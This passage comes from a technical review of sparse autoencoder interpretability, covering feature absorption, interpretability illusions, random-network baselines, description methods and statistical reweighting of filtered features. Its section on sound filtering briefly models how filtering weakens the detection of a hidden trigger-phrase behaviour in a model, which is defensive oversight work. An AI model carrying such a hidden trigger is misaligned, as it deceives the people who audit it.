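2. The "starts with S" feature's encoder weights become negative along the "short" direction, which switches the feature off on that word.
3. Only one feature now fires on "short", and the reconstruction is as good as before.

To see that nothing is lost, let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

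$$w_1 = u - \delta v, \quad w_2 = v, \quad d_1 = u, \quad d_2 = v + \delta u$$

On "short", the activation vector is $u + v$. The first feature's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$$

which is exactly right for every $\delta$. If a share $p$ of tokens are "short" and a share $q$ are other words that start with S, the average total activation is $p(2 - \delta) + q$. With $p$ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.20, the values in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25. If decoder directions must have length 1, as in the first section, the activation on "short" has to be 1.41 and the total is 0.27, which is still a saving.

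The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that fires on most tokens starting with S does not fire on "short", and a feature for variants of that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating the "short" feature affected the answer far more than ablating any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model does represent that "short" starts with S, and the exception is only in the SAE.

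An accurate description of the first feature would have to list every exception, as in "words that start with S, except 'short'", and the list can get long. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the affected features can cover fewer cases and become harder to interpret. The exceptions make such a feature look complex, but they are a side effect of the sparsity penalty and so are poor evidence about the model.

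This is a reason to distrust some low-scoring features, but it applies to high-scoring ones too. A feature with only a few exceptions, like the watermelon feature, will usually pass the filter. Deleting an absorbed feature also loses information. The "short" feature, for example, carries the model's information about that word's first letter.

A sparsity penalty can also make features look simpler than what the model represents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a single "fruit" feature is cheaper than separate features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ of these concepts are active at once, and each adds a component of size $\alpha$ to the direction they share. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, separate features cost $k\lambda$. The single feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

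$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active concepts and $\alpha$ = 1, the threshold is 1.5. In 30 tests on artificial data, the switch always came within 15% of the predicted value. A "fruit" feature would be easy to explain and would probably pass any filter, even though the SAE no longer separates the fruits that the model distinguishes.

### Patterns that people see in noise

People who examine low-scoring features by hand may also see patterns that mean nothing. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) measured this in an early language model, before SAEs came into use. Annotators read sets of ten sentences taken from questions, Wikipedia and novels. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that most activated a random direction, and some contained sentences chosen at random. Both annotators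 saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. In another 38% of the sets of random sentences, only one annotator saw a pattern.

So at least one person saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, though there were only 29. Anyone who claims to have found the rule behind a low-scoring feature should therefore test it on new text. This applies to the eight low-scoring features that Tian and colleagues judged interpretable, and to the patterns that the DECODE experts thought the explainers had missed.

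The patterns for neurons were often misleading as well. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in text from Quora, sentences beginning with dates in Wikipedia, and descriptions of people taking things out of coats and briefcases in novels. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the extreme sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adds that looking only at the most activating inputs is unreliable.

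Automatic explanations of SAE features can be wrong in a similar way. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was explained as "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The explanation of another feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was much more accurate. That feature fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it made the model write about coffee.

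These are a few hand-picked cases, and the researchers don't report interpretability scores for them. But random test passages would rarely show that the explanation is wrong, so a feature for a string of letters would look like a feature for a concept.

### High scores without learning

SAE features from a network with random weights can score about as high as features from a trained one, which suggests that low scores do not reliably identify artefacts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model had very similar scores, but the gap was wider in small models.

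The researchers also ran the trained models with new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word entered as a different vector every time. Scores fell to about chance. This suggests that features in random networks are explainable because each token always enters as the same vector, and random weights preserve some of that regularity. For example, one feature from an untrained network fires on the word "papers".

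Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features there are more abstract. The average interpretability score didn't show this difference.

They also plotted this spread against the score for individual features in the largest model. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a kind of complexity and interpretability scores. In the random networks, features that fired on more varied tokens scored lower. This tendency was weaker in the trained network, where some features fired on varied tokens and still scored high. These results fit the idea that filtering favours simple features, but noisy and polysemantic features also fire on varied tokens, so complexity may not be what lowers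 the scores.

The explainer can fail to identify even a simple feature. One feature from a random network fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but the explainer described it as nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. However, this restriction still leaves room for a substantial learned component, and the encoder was free to learn. When they instead fixed the encoder weights at random values, so that training could not determine what each feature responded to, only about 30% of features scored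 above 0.7. The score therefore carries some information, but a high score is not enough to show that a feature is genuine.

Other measures are better at distinguishing trained models and SAEs from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while interpretability scores could still be high. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that one score based on labelled concepts fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations.

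Heap and colleagues' results mean that a filter can't be justified by claiming that the features it keeps are ones the model has learned. The results don't show that low-scoring features are meaningful. Heap and colleagues also caution that the results don't mean SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

### When filtering is sound

Whether to filter depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For the reasons given in the first section, researchers can use a filtered set to give examples and to show that a certain kind of feature exists, but not to show what proportion of features are of that kind. Filtering is also a sensible way to choose candidates for further study, because the only harm is losing some good ones. Even to show that a kind of feature exists, researchers need to test the chosen feature by other means, because some of the top scorers among a million features on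 a noisy test will have scored well by chance, and random networks have high-scoring features too.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors, and a neuron that makes it choose masculine words. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can distinguish the two. A high score for either explanation wouldn't help, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

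Filtering is also unsound when the aim is to show that a set of features covers what a model represents, because removing features can only reduce coverage. Even an unfiltered SAE may leave out much of it. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, which fired at very different rates. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among those that fired most often.

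The risk is greatest when someone uses a filtered set of features to rule out a hidden behaviour, such as a model acting differently in response to a rare phrase. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has such a behaviour and, if it does, a 60% chance that the SAE has a feature for it. Assume also that a researcher who sees the feature will recognise it. Finding nothing among all the features then lowers the probability of the behaviour from 10% to about 4%. If a filter has only a 30% chance of keeping that feature, finding nothing among the remaining features lowers the probability only to about 8%.

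## Describing and testing complex features more fully

A researcher who wants to keep complex features can study the low-scoring ones more closely before discarding any. Better descriptions help with some of them, and a few tests work without a description. The reported gains are often smaller than they first appear, partly because a longer or more flexible description is easier to fit to any feature.

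### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature has several triggers, the obvious remedy is to describe each one separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this by clustering a feature's activating text before describing it:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens through the model and collect 1,000 whose average activation is in the feature's top 1%.
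2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster and ask what they have in common.

The method, PRISM, always produces five descriptions of a feature. If they resemble one another, the feature probably represents one concept. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic, PRISM produced very different descriptions, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

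As in FADE's clarity measure, a language model tests a description by writing new text that expresses it, and the score is the AUC for distinguishing this text from control text. The last column of the table gives results for OpenAI's original pipeline in the GPT-2 XL row, and for a method that uses the feature's output, described below, in the other rows.

| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method |
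|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 in the first row is the score for the best of five attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.64, which comes from a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, although the average was only 0.52. If a neuron had five triggers, text about any of them should activate it, so all five descriptions should score well. The results show that PRISM tends to find at least one good description of a neuron, but not that it finds several.

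SAE features show no clear gain. Those figures may be too low, because the printed formula for the AUC gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature is zero on most text. The researchers ran the check with swapped descriptions only on GPT-2 XL, so it is unclear what score a useless description of an SAE feature would get.

PRISM should help most when a feature's triggers occur in different kinds of text. For the hypothetical closing feature, code, dialogue and text with brackets might well fall into separate clusters. But the clusters reflect what a whole excerpt is about, so the sixth-word feature would get five descriptions of irrelevant topics. The method also needs a strong language model to label every cluster, because smaller ones gave generic descriptions.

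### Descriptions from the output and the weights

Some features, like the "reputation" feature whose inputs follow no simple pattern, are easier to describe by their effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for describing features this way. Both take little compute, and neither has to search a large body of text for activating examples. VocabProj calculates which tokens the feature's direction promotes and suppresses, and gives a language model the top 50 of each to summarise. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 short random passages, and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

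These output descriptions work best alongside the usual descriptions of what activates a feature. For example, one feature fires in text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output description was more general, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

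Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it affects. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers generate three sets of text, steering the model with a different feature for each. A judge then has to pick the set that matches the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

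For residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from activating examples passed the input test for about 57% of features. Giving the explainer the output tokens as well raised this to 67%. Across both tests, combining methods gained 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method for this model, a decent improvement for one extra matrix multiplication per feature.

The researchers also tried to activate 1,850 features that had seemed dead, using prompts based on what each feature promotes or suppresses. They succeeded with 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. However, they tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature and counted a single activation as success. In 73% of the successes, a prompt consisting of a start marker and one other token was enough, while sentences written by a language model worked in only 12%. Many seemingly dead features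 can therefore fire, but it is unclear how often they would do so on ordinary text.

Output tokens can't describe every feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect difficulty with position features, which don't correspond to words. The nullspace features that adjust a model's confidence would also be hard to describe this way, since the tokens they promote are mostly rare and meaningless.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for functions that don't involve particular words. Their method uses only the weights of the SAE and the model, with no text and no language model to write explanations. Like VocabProj, it finds the tokens that a feature promotes, and multiplying the feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings also shows which input tokens tend to switch it on. A further calculation concerns the next attention layer. Each attention head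 there compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match. Leaving out a normalisation step, the match between feature $i$ at the current token and feature $j$ at another is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(d_i W_Q)\cdot(d_j W_K)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights and $m$ is the length of the resulting vectors. A feature might therefore have the description "makes a token look for tokens with feature 512", which no list of activating examples would suggest.

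Liu and Deng first count the features that promote a coherent group of output tokens. A feature qualifies if its ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents their meaning, and if its effect falls mainly on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B version qualify. The researchers set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer, so these shares partly reflect that choice. The spelling requirement also favours features for variants of one word, such as "ex", "Ex" and "EX", so using it as a filter would introduce the bias that this kind of work is meant to avoid.

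The researchers also examined the features that fail the interpretability filter. In most layers of the Gemma models, these features tend to match more strongly with other features in the next layer's attention than features that pass do. To test whether such matches affect attention, the researchers ablated features predicted from the weights to focus a head's attention on a few targets. Removing one of these features changed that head's attention more than removing a matched control did in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. For features predicted to attract attention, the figure was 88% to 98%.

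This is good causal evidence that some features affect where the model attends. However, it covers only features already selected using their weights, each tested on the text that activates it most, and a change in attention may not change the model's answer. The resulting descriptions also refer to other features, which must then be described too. Still, a researcher can run the calculation on every feature in an SAE before deciding which ones to drop.

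### Agents that test their own explanations

Activating examples alone can't show whether a feature responds to coffee or to the letters "coff", so someone has to test it on a word like "coffin". An agent (a language model that can run experiments) can run such tests by proposing an explanation, writing text that might refute it, and revising the explanation after seeing the activations.

The approach began with image models. MAIA, an agent that Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates or edits images to test what a neuron responds to. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies it to SAE features. The agent starts from the images that activate the feature most, can run a few small experiments, and has to report whether the experiments confirmed its label or the label is based only on the starting images.

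*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) spent about $65 using MAIA to describe 100 neurons in one image model and $116 in another. On the first run, MAIA gave no description for roughly 10 of the neurons in the first model and 20 in the second. At those rates, describing all 16,384 features of a typical small SAE would cost between $11,000 and $19,000. An agent like MAIA therefore makes more sense for features that have already failed a cheap test than for a whole SAE.

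Later systems apply the idea to text. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes explanations, a second writes text to test them, a third examines the resulting activations, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses 24 test cases by default, including edge cases and cases designed to mislead, and aims for 80% accuracy. *From Input to Output* (2026) has the agent maintain linked hypotheses about what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. The agent can revise any of these hypotheses after an intervention, and it saves successful strategies for later features.

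Agents should help most with features whose response depends on meaning or on an unusual condition, because they can write the near misses that random text seldom contains. They can also write long passages, so they could test whether a word two hundred tokens back affects the response. But an agent has to generate the right hypothesis first, and failing on "coffin" would not lead it to a rule like "every sixth word".

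### Whether a longer description can fit anything

All these methods make descriptions more flexible by allowing several concepts, adding information about the output, or permitting revisions after a failure. A sceptic could object that a flexible enough description will fit any feature, even one that fires at random. At the extreme, the description could list the passages the explainer saw.

Scoring on new passages catches that extreme case, since a list of old passages doesn't help to predict new ones. It is much less effective at catching descriptions padded with guesses. Suppose a description names one real trigger and nineteen wrong ones, each of which occurs in one random passage in a thousand. The wrong ones make the scorer predict activation on about 2% of inactive passages, which lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.01. Adding wrong guesses therefore barely lowers a description's score,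 while a correct guess raises it.

The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is even easier to pass. It uses the highest activation in each sentence, so one successful sentence out of five can be enough. If a description names five subjects, only one of which activates the feature, and each sentence uses one subject at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one sentence will use the subject that activates the feature. The researchers suspect that longer descriptions do better on this test because they make a sentence more likely to contain an activating token.

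A fairer test checks each part of a description separately and compares it with descriptions of the same length taken from other features. PRISM's average score on GPT-2 XL is measured this way. The gap between 0.65 and 0.52 shows that PRISM's descriptions carry information about the neuron, though it is much smaller than the gap between 0.85 and 0.5.

Agents can also pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose an explanation is right on 70% of cases in the long run and needs at least 20 out of 24 right to reach an 80% threshold. It will pass by luck 11% of the time. An agent that tries five such explanations, each on new cases, and stops at the first success will accept one of them 44% of the time. The remedy is a final test on cases not used in the search.

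*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) shows that this is a practical problem. Its agents had the reverse task of finding an SAE feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese, using tests they designed. The researchers then tried the chosen features on eight new Portuguese sentences and twelve contrasting controls. Features that looked promising to the agents often did badly, and the one Google's Gemini chose missed several of the Portuguese sentences.

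The features chosen by Sol, an OpenAI model, and by a human expert both separated the two sets perfectly. But Sol's feature was only weakly active compared with others in the SAE, so it scored about 4 on a measure of how strongly a feature stands out, while the expert's scored 100. A description can therefore pass a clean held-out test and still belong to a minor feature. In the benchmark, success depended less on how much an agent searched than on whether it designed informative counterexamples.

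### Tests that need no description

Another way to avoid overlong descriptions is to test features without describing them. Paulo and Belrose tried two such tests on SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

In intruder detection, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at similar strength, and the judge must pick the one that doesn't activate it. The active tokens are marked, as are about as many random tokens in the intruder, so counting marks should not help much. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

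Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and averaged 65%, or 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, but were mostly lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. People and language models agreed more closely on this test than on the explanation-based scores, but for those scores the people had a different task from the model.

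The test works well for patterns that are easy to see but hard to put into words. Features with a few triggers also do fairly well on it. Suppose the closing feature's three triggers are equally common, and the judge can group similar passages but doesn't notice what the triggers share. The judge picks the passage that resembles none of the others, guessing if there are several. Over the 81 equally likely combinations of triggers, the judge would be right 56% of the time. With twenty triggers, accuracy would fall to 24%, barely above chance.

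A feature that merges three unrelated concepts would also get 56%, so intruder detection doesn't distinguish complex features from polysemantic ones. It also doesn't help with features that depend on distant context, because the passages are as short as those in the standard pipeline.

Paulo and Belrose looked for graded features using a variant in which all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If the features simply measured the degree of something, both tasks should have been about equally easy. They found no clear evidence of such features, but they could rule out that most features are on-off switches with one meaning.

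The cost is a few dozen questions per feature to a fairly capable model. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak, with an average accuracy of 27%. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers tried a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters. It turns the passages into vectors and calculates how much closer a new activating passage $q$ is to other activating passages than to inactive ones:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)\right)$$

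Here $E^+$ and $E^-$ are sets of $N$ activating and inactive passages. The method makes the same comparison for an inactive passage and converts the results into an AUC. The AUC was close to 0.5 except for the strongest activations, where it was 0.64 to 0.70, and its correlation with human scores was only 0.48. The encoder compares whole passages and probably makes little use of the marks on the active tokens, so a low score from this test is a poor reason to drop a feature.

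### Returning to neurons

If some of a feature's complexity comes from SAE training, as it does with absorption, a better description of the feature will mostly describe an artefact. Some researchers now prefer to study the model's own neurons, which doesn't require training a second network.

One reason for leaving neurons behind was that circuits built from them seemed to need far too many parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this was partly due to how researchers had made the comparison. They used sentences such as "The parents", after which Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserves this preference. With $m$ standing for the difference between the two logits, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

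$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ comes from the whole model, $m(C)$ from the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with all units fixed. If the three differences are 4, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

Earlier work had measured the vector that an MLP block outputs, in which each number mixes many neurons. Measuring the neurons' activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then switched to a better method of estimating each unit's effect. They got nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences with about 200 neurons, which is about as many units as they needed with SAE features for the same blocks.

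A small circuit may still be hard to understand, and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task. But the researchers also tested a harder task, naming the capital of the state that a city is in. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

Neurons may also look more polysemantic than they are because researchers describe them only by their inputs. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), but its automatic description doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar case with a neuron for the Titanic. Its apparently unrelated functions often turned out to be predicting "boat" as the next word, which researchers had missed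 because they looked only at earlier text.

These cases support output-based descriptions as much as they support neurons. They also help explain how Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata stresses that the figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

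Tigges and colleagues provide firmer tests. They had agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model used the descriptions to tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison, as it is in SAEBench. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and put back the activations that a language model predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

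Neurons have also been useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, the directions of greatest variance gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata argues that later design changes made image networks much easier to interpret, so this result may not hold for newer ones.

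The neuron studies also filter, but they remove weak activations instead of whole units. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's activations, and Cammarata's figures, too, depend on how many weak activations are counted. Tigges and colleagues did test what this leaves out, and found that setting the weakest 92% of activations in the model's expert blocks to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

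inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 38% in the smallest version to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if almost every neuron has a short and accurate description, a full account of how a large model processes one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

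## Analysing features without a hard cut-off

However good the descriptions become, some features will still score low. Researchers can keep the filter and report exactly what it removed, or they can change how they sample, weight or select features.

### Reporting what the filter removed

To judge a filtered result, readers need to know how many features each filter removed, how those features differ from the ones it kept, and how the result changes as the cut-off moves. Take the invented SAE from earlier with 700 simple and 300 complex features, of which a cut-off kept 560 and 90. Suppose that cut-off was 0.70 and that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. Other cut-offs would then give these results:

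| Cut-off | Simple kept | Complex kept | Complex share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 698 | 279 | 29% |
| 0.60 | 677 | 205 | 23% |
| 0.70 | 560 | 90 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 306 | 19 | 6% |

A paper that gave only the row for 0.70 would report that 14% of features are complex. The other rows show that this figure depends mainly on the cut-off, and adding them requires no further scoring.

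Real criteria can differ this much too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* uses a cut-off of 50% on its intruder test. The released code also stores a weaker criterion, that the judge does significantly better than chance, and 61 of 141 features meet it. With the median number of questions, 42, the judge needs only 14 right answers (33%) for a feature to meet the weaker criterion.

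Sample sizes can hide what a filter removed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares features that stop firing when an adjective is added to a noun in the prompt with features that keep firing. Before scoring, the researchers discarded any feature for which they had only the strongest activations, because SAEBench's test also needs weaker ones. They collected spare candidates so that up to 100 features per group would remain. Readers therefore can't tell from a sample of 100 how many features the rule removed, or whether one group lost more than the other.

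Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist with five items: the body of text, how the researchers sampled activating examples, the number of random draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. The number of features each filter removed would be a useful addition. Their comparison of four bodies of text used only features that fired on all four (189 of 264 for Apertus and 190 of 258 for Pythia), so it would have left out a feature that fires only on computer code.

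Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a check to run before trusting the scores. The researcher repeats the scoring with new random draws and calculates the reliability (ICC), which should be at least 0.5. The lists of top-scoring features should also overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This second requirement is very lenient, since with 240 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature already have about 2.5 times the overlap expected by chance. They describe passing as a minimum condition, and someone who plans to study the top ten features should require much more.

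### Sampling every kind of feature

A random sample taken before filtering is unbiased, but it may contain few or no features of a rare kind. The SAE that Sun and colleagues used to study the last layer of Gemma 2 2B had roughly 105 dense features out of 16,384. A random sample of 200 would include 1.3 of them on average, and none 28% of the time.

Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the features into groups first and sampling from each. The estimate for the whole SAE is then

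$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of all features that belong to group $h$ and $\bar{y}_h$ is the average in the sample from that group. Suppose a researcher samples 50 dense features, which average 0.55, and 150 others, which average 0.80. The plain average of the 200 is 0.74, but the weighted estimate is 0.80, because dense features are only 0.6% of the SAE. The researcher also gets a figure for dense features based on 50 cases instead of one or two. The groups can be based on anything the researcher can measure for every feature, such as nonlocality, the interpretability score itself or, as in DAME, the share of activation.

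The choice of which features to compare can determine the result. The Boltz-1 researchers first compared the most and least stable features after matching them on firing frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. They then sampled 50 features from each of three bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. This was sensible, but they chose the range after seeing earlier results, so the share of interpretable features they found doesn't apply to the whole SAE.

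### Weighting by firing frequency

Even with every feature in the sample, the usual average may answer the wrong question. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that counting every feature equally hides frequent features that nobody understands. Someone who runs an ordinary text through the model and looks at what fires will see the frequent features most often. They therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which feature $i$ fires:

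$$\bar{S}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i S_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Their extreme example is an SAE in which nearly all features recognise particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable ones do most of the reconstruction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 9,900 word-pair features each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.95, and 100 dense features each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.10. The unweighted average score is 0.94, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.12, which is a much better guide to how interpretable someone would find the active features.

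The choice of average affected the results when Smith and colleagues compared several designs of SAE, each with about 131,000 features, trained on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The equal averages showed no clear pattern. The weighted averages fell as more features were active per token, except in the design with their new penalty on frequent features, where the average started to rise again at high numbers of active features. The researchers couldn't explain this rise.

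They worried that the penalty might split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to understand. Such a split would not improve the frequency-weighted average score, because five pieces that each fire a fifth as often as the original and have the same score carry the same total weight.

Weighting features can also make comparisons between SAEs fairer. Wider SAEs have a different mix of frequent and rare features than narrower ones, so Tian and colleagues reweighted the features to remove this difference. Wider SAEs still had lower average sensitivity after the reweighting.

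The drawback of a frequency-weighted average is that rare features have almost no weight. A feature that responds to a rare trigger phrase, for example, might be the one a safety researcher most needs to find. The weights also depend on the text, so a feature can have a large weight in chat data and a small one in Wikipedia.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Sometimes only the kept features are available, for example when someone reanalyses a published set. If the chance of passing the filter is known for each kind of feature, a standard method from medical statistics can correct the result. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* explains it with people who have a 25% chance of entering a dataset. Each one who does enter counts as four, which makes up for the three who are missing. In general, with $K$ as the set of kept features and $\pi_i$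 as the probability of keeping feature $i$,

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in K} 1/\pi_i}$$

In the invented SAE, the filter kept 80% of simple features and 30% of complex ones. Each kept simple feature gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each kept complex one a weight of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, so the 560 simple and 90 complex features that remain count as the original 700 and 300. Suppose that ablating a feature changes the model's answer for 20% of simple features and 60% of complex ones. Without weights, the share of kept features that change the answer is (112 + 54)/650, or 26%. With weights, it is (112 × 1.25 + 54 × 3.33)/1,000 = 32%, which matches the share across all features in the SAE.

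This works only if the complex features that passed the filter resemble those that failed. They may not, since a complex feature probably passes because its rule is easier to describe.

The method fails if the filter never keeps any feature from a group. Suppose a test on shortened text rejects every feature that depends on distant context. No such features are left to weight, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* points out that a larger sample doesn't help. If the filter had removed all 300 complex features, the weighted share would be 20%, with no sign of an error. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* notes that the kept data alone can't reveal this problem, and recommends testing how much the result would change if it were present.

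Reweighting also fails if nobody can tell which features are complex. The researcher then knows only that 65% of all features passed. Weighting every kept feature by 1/0.65 doesn't change the proportions, so the estimate stays at 26%. A proxy such as nonlocality helps only as far as it predicts which features pass.

Very small probabilities cause a further difficulty, because a few features then carry most of the weight. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

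$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

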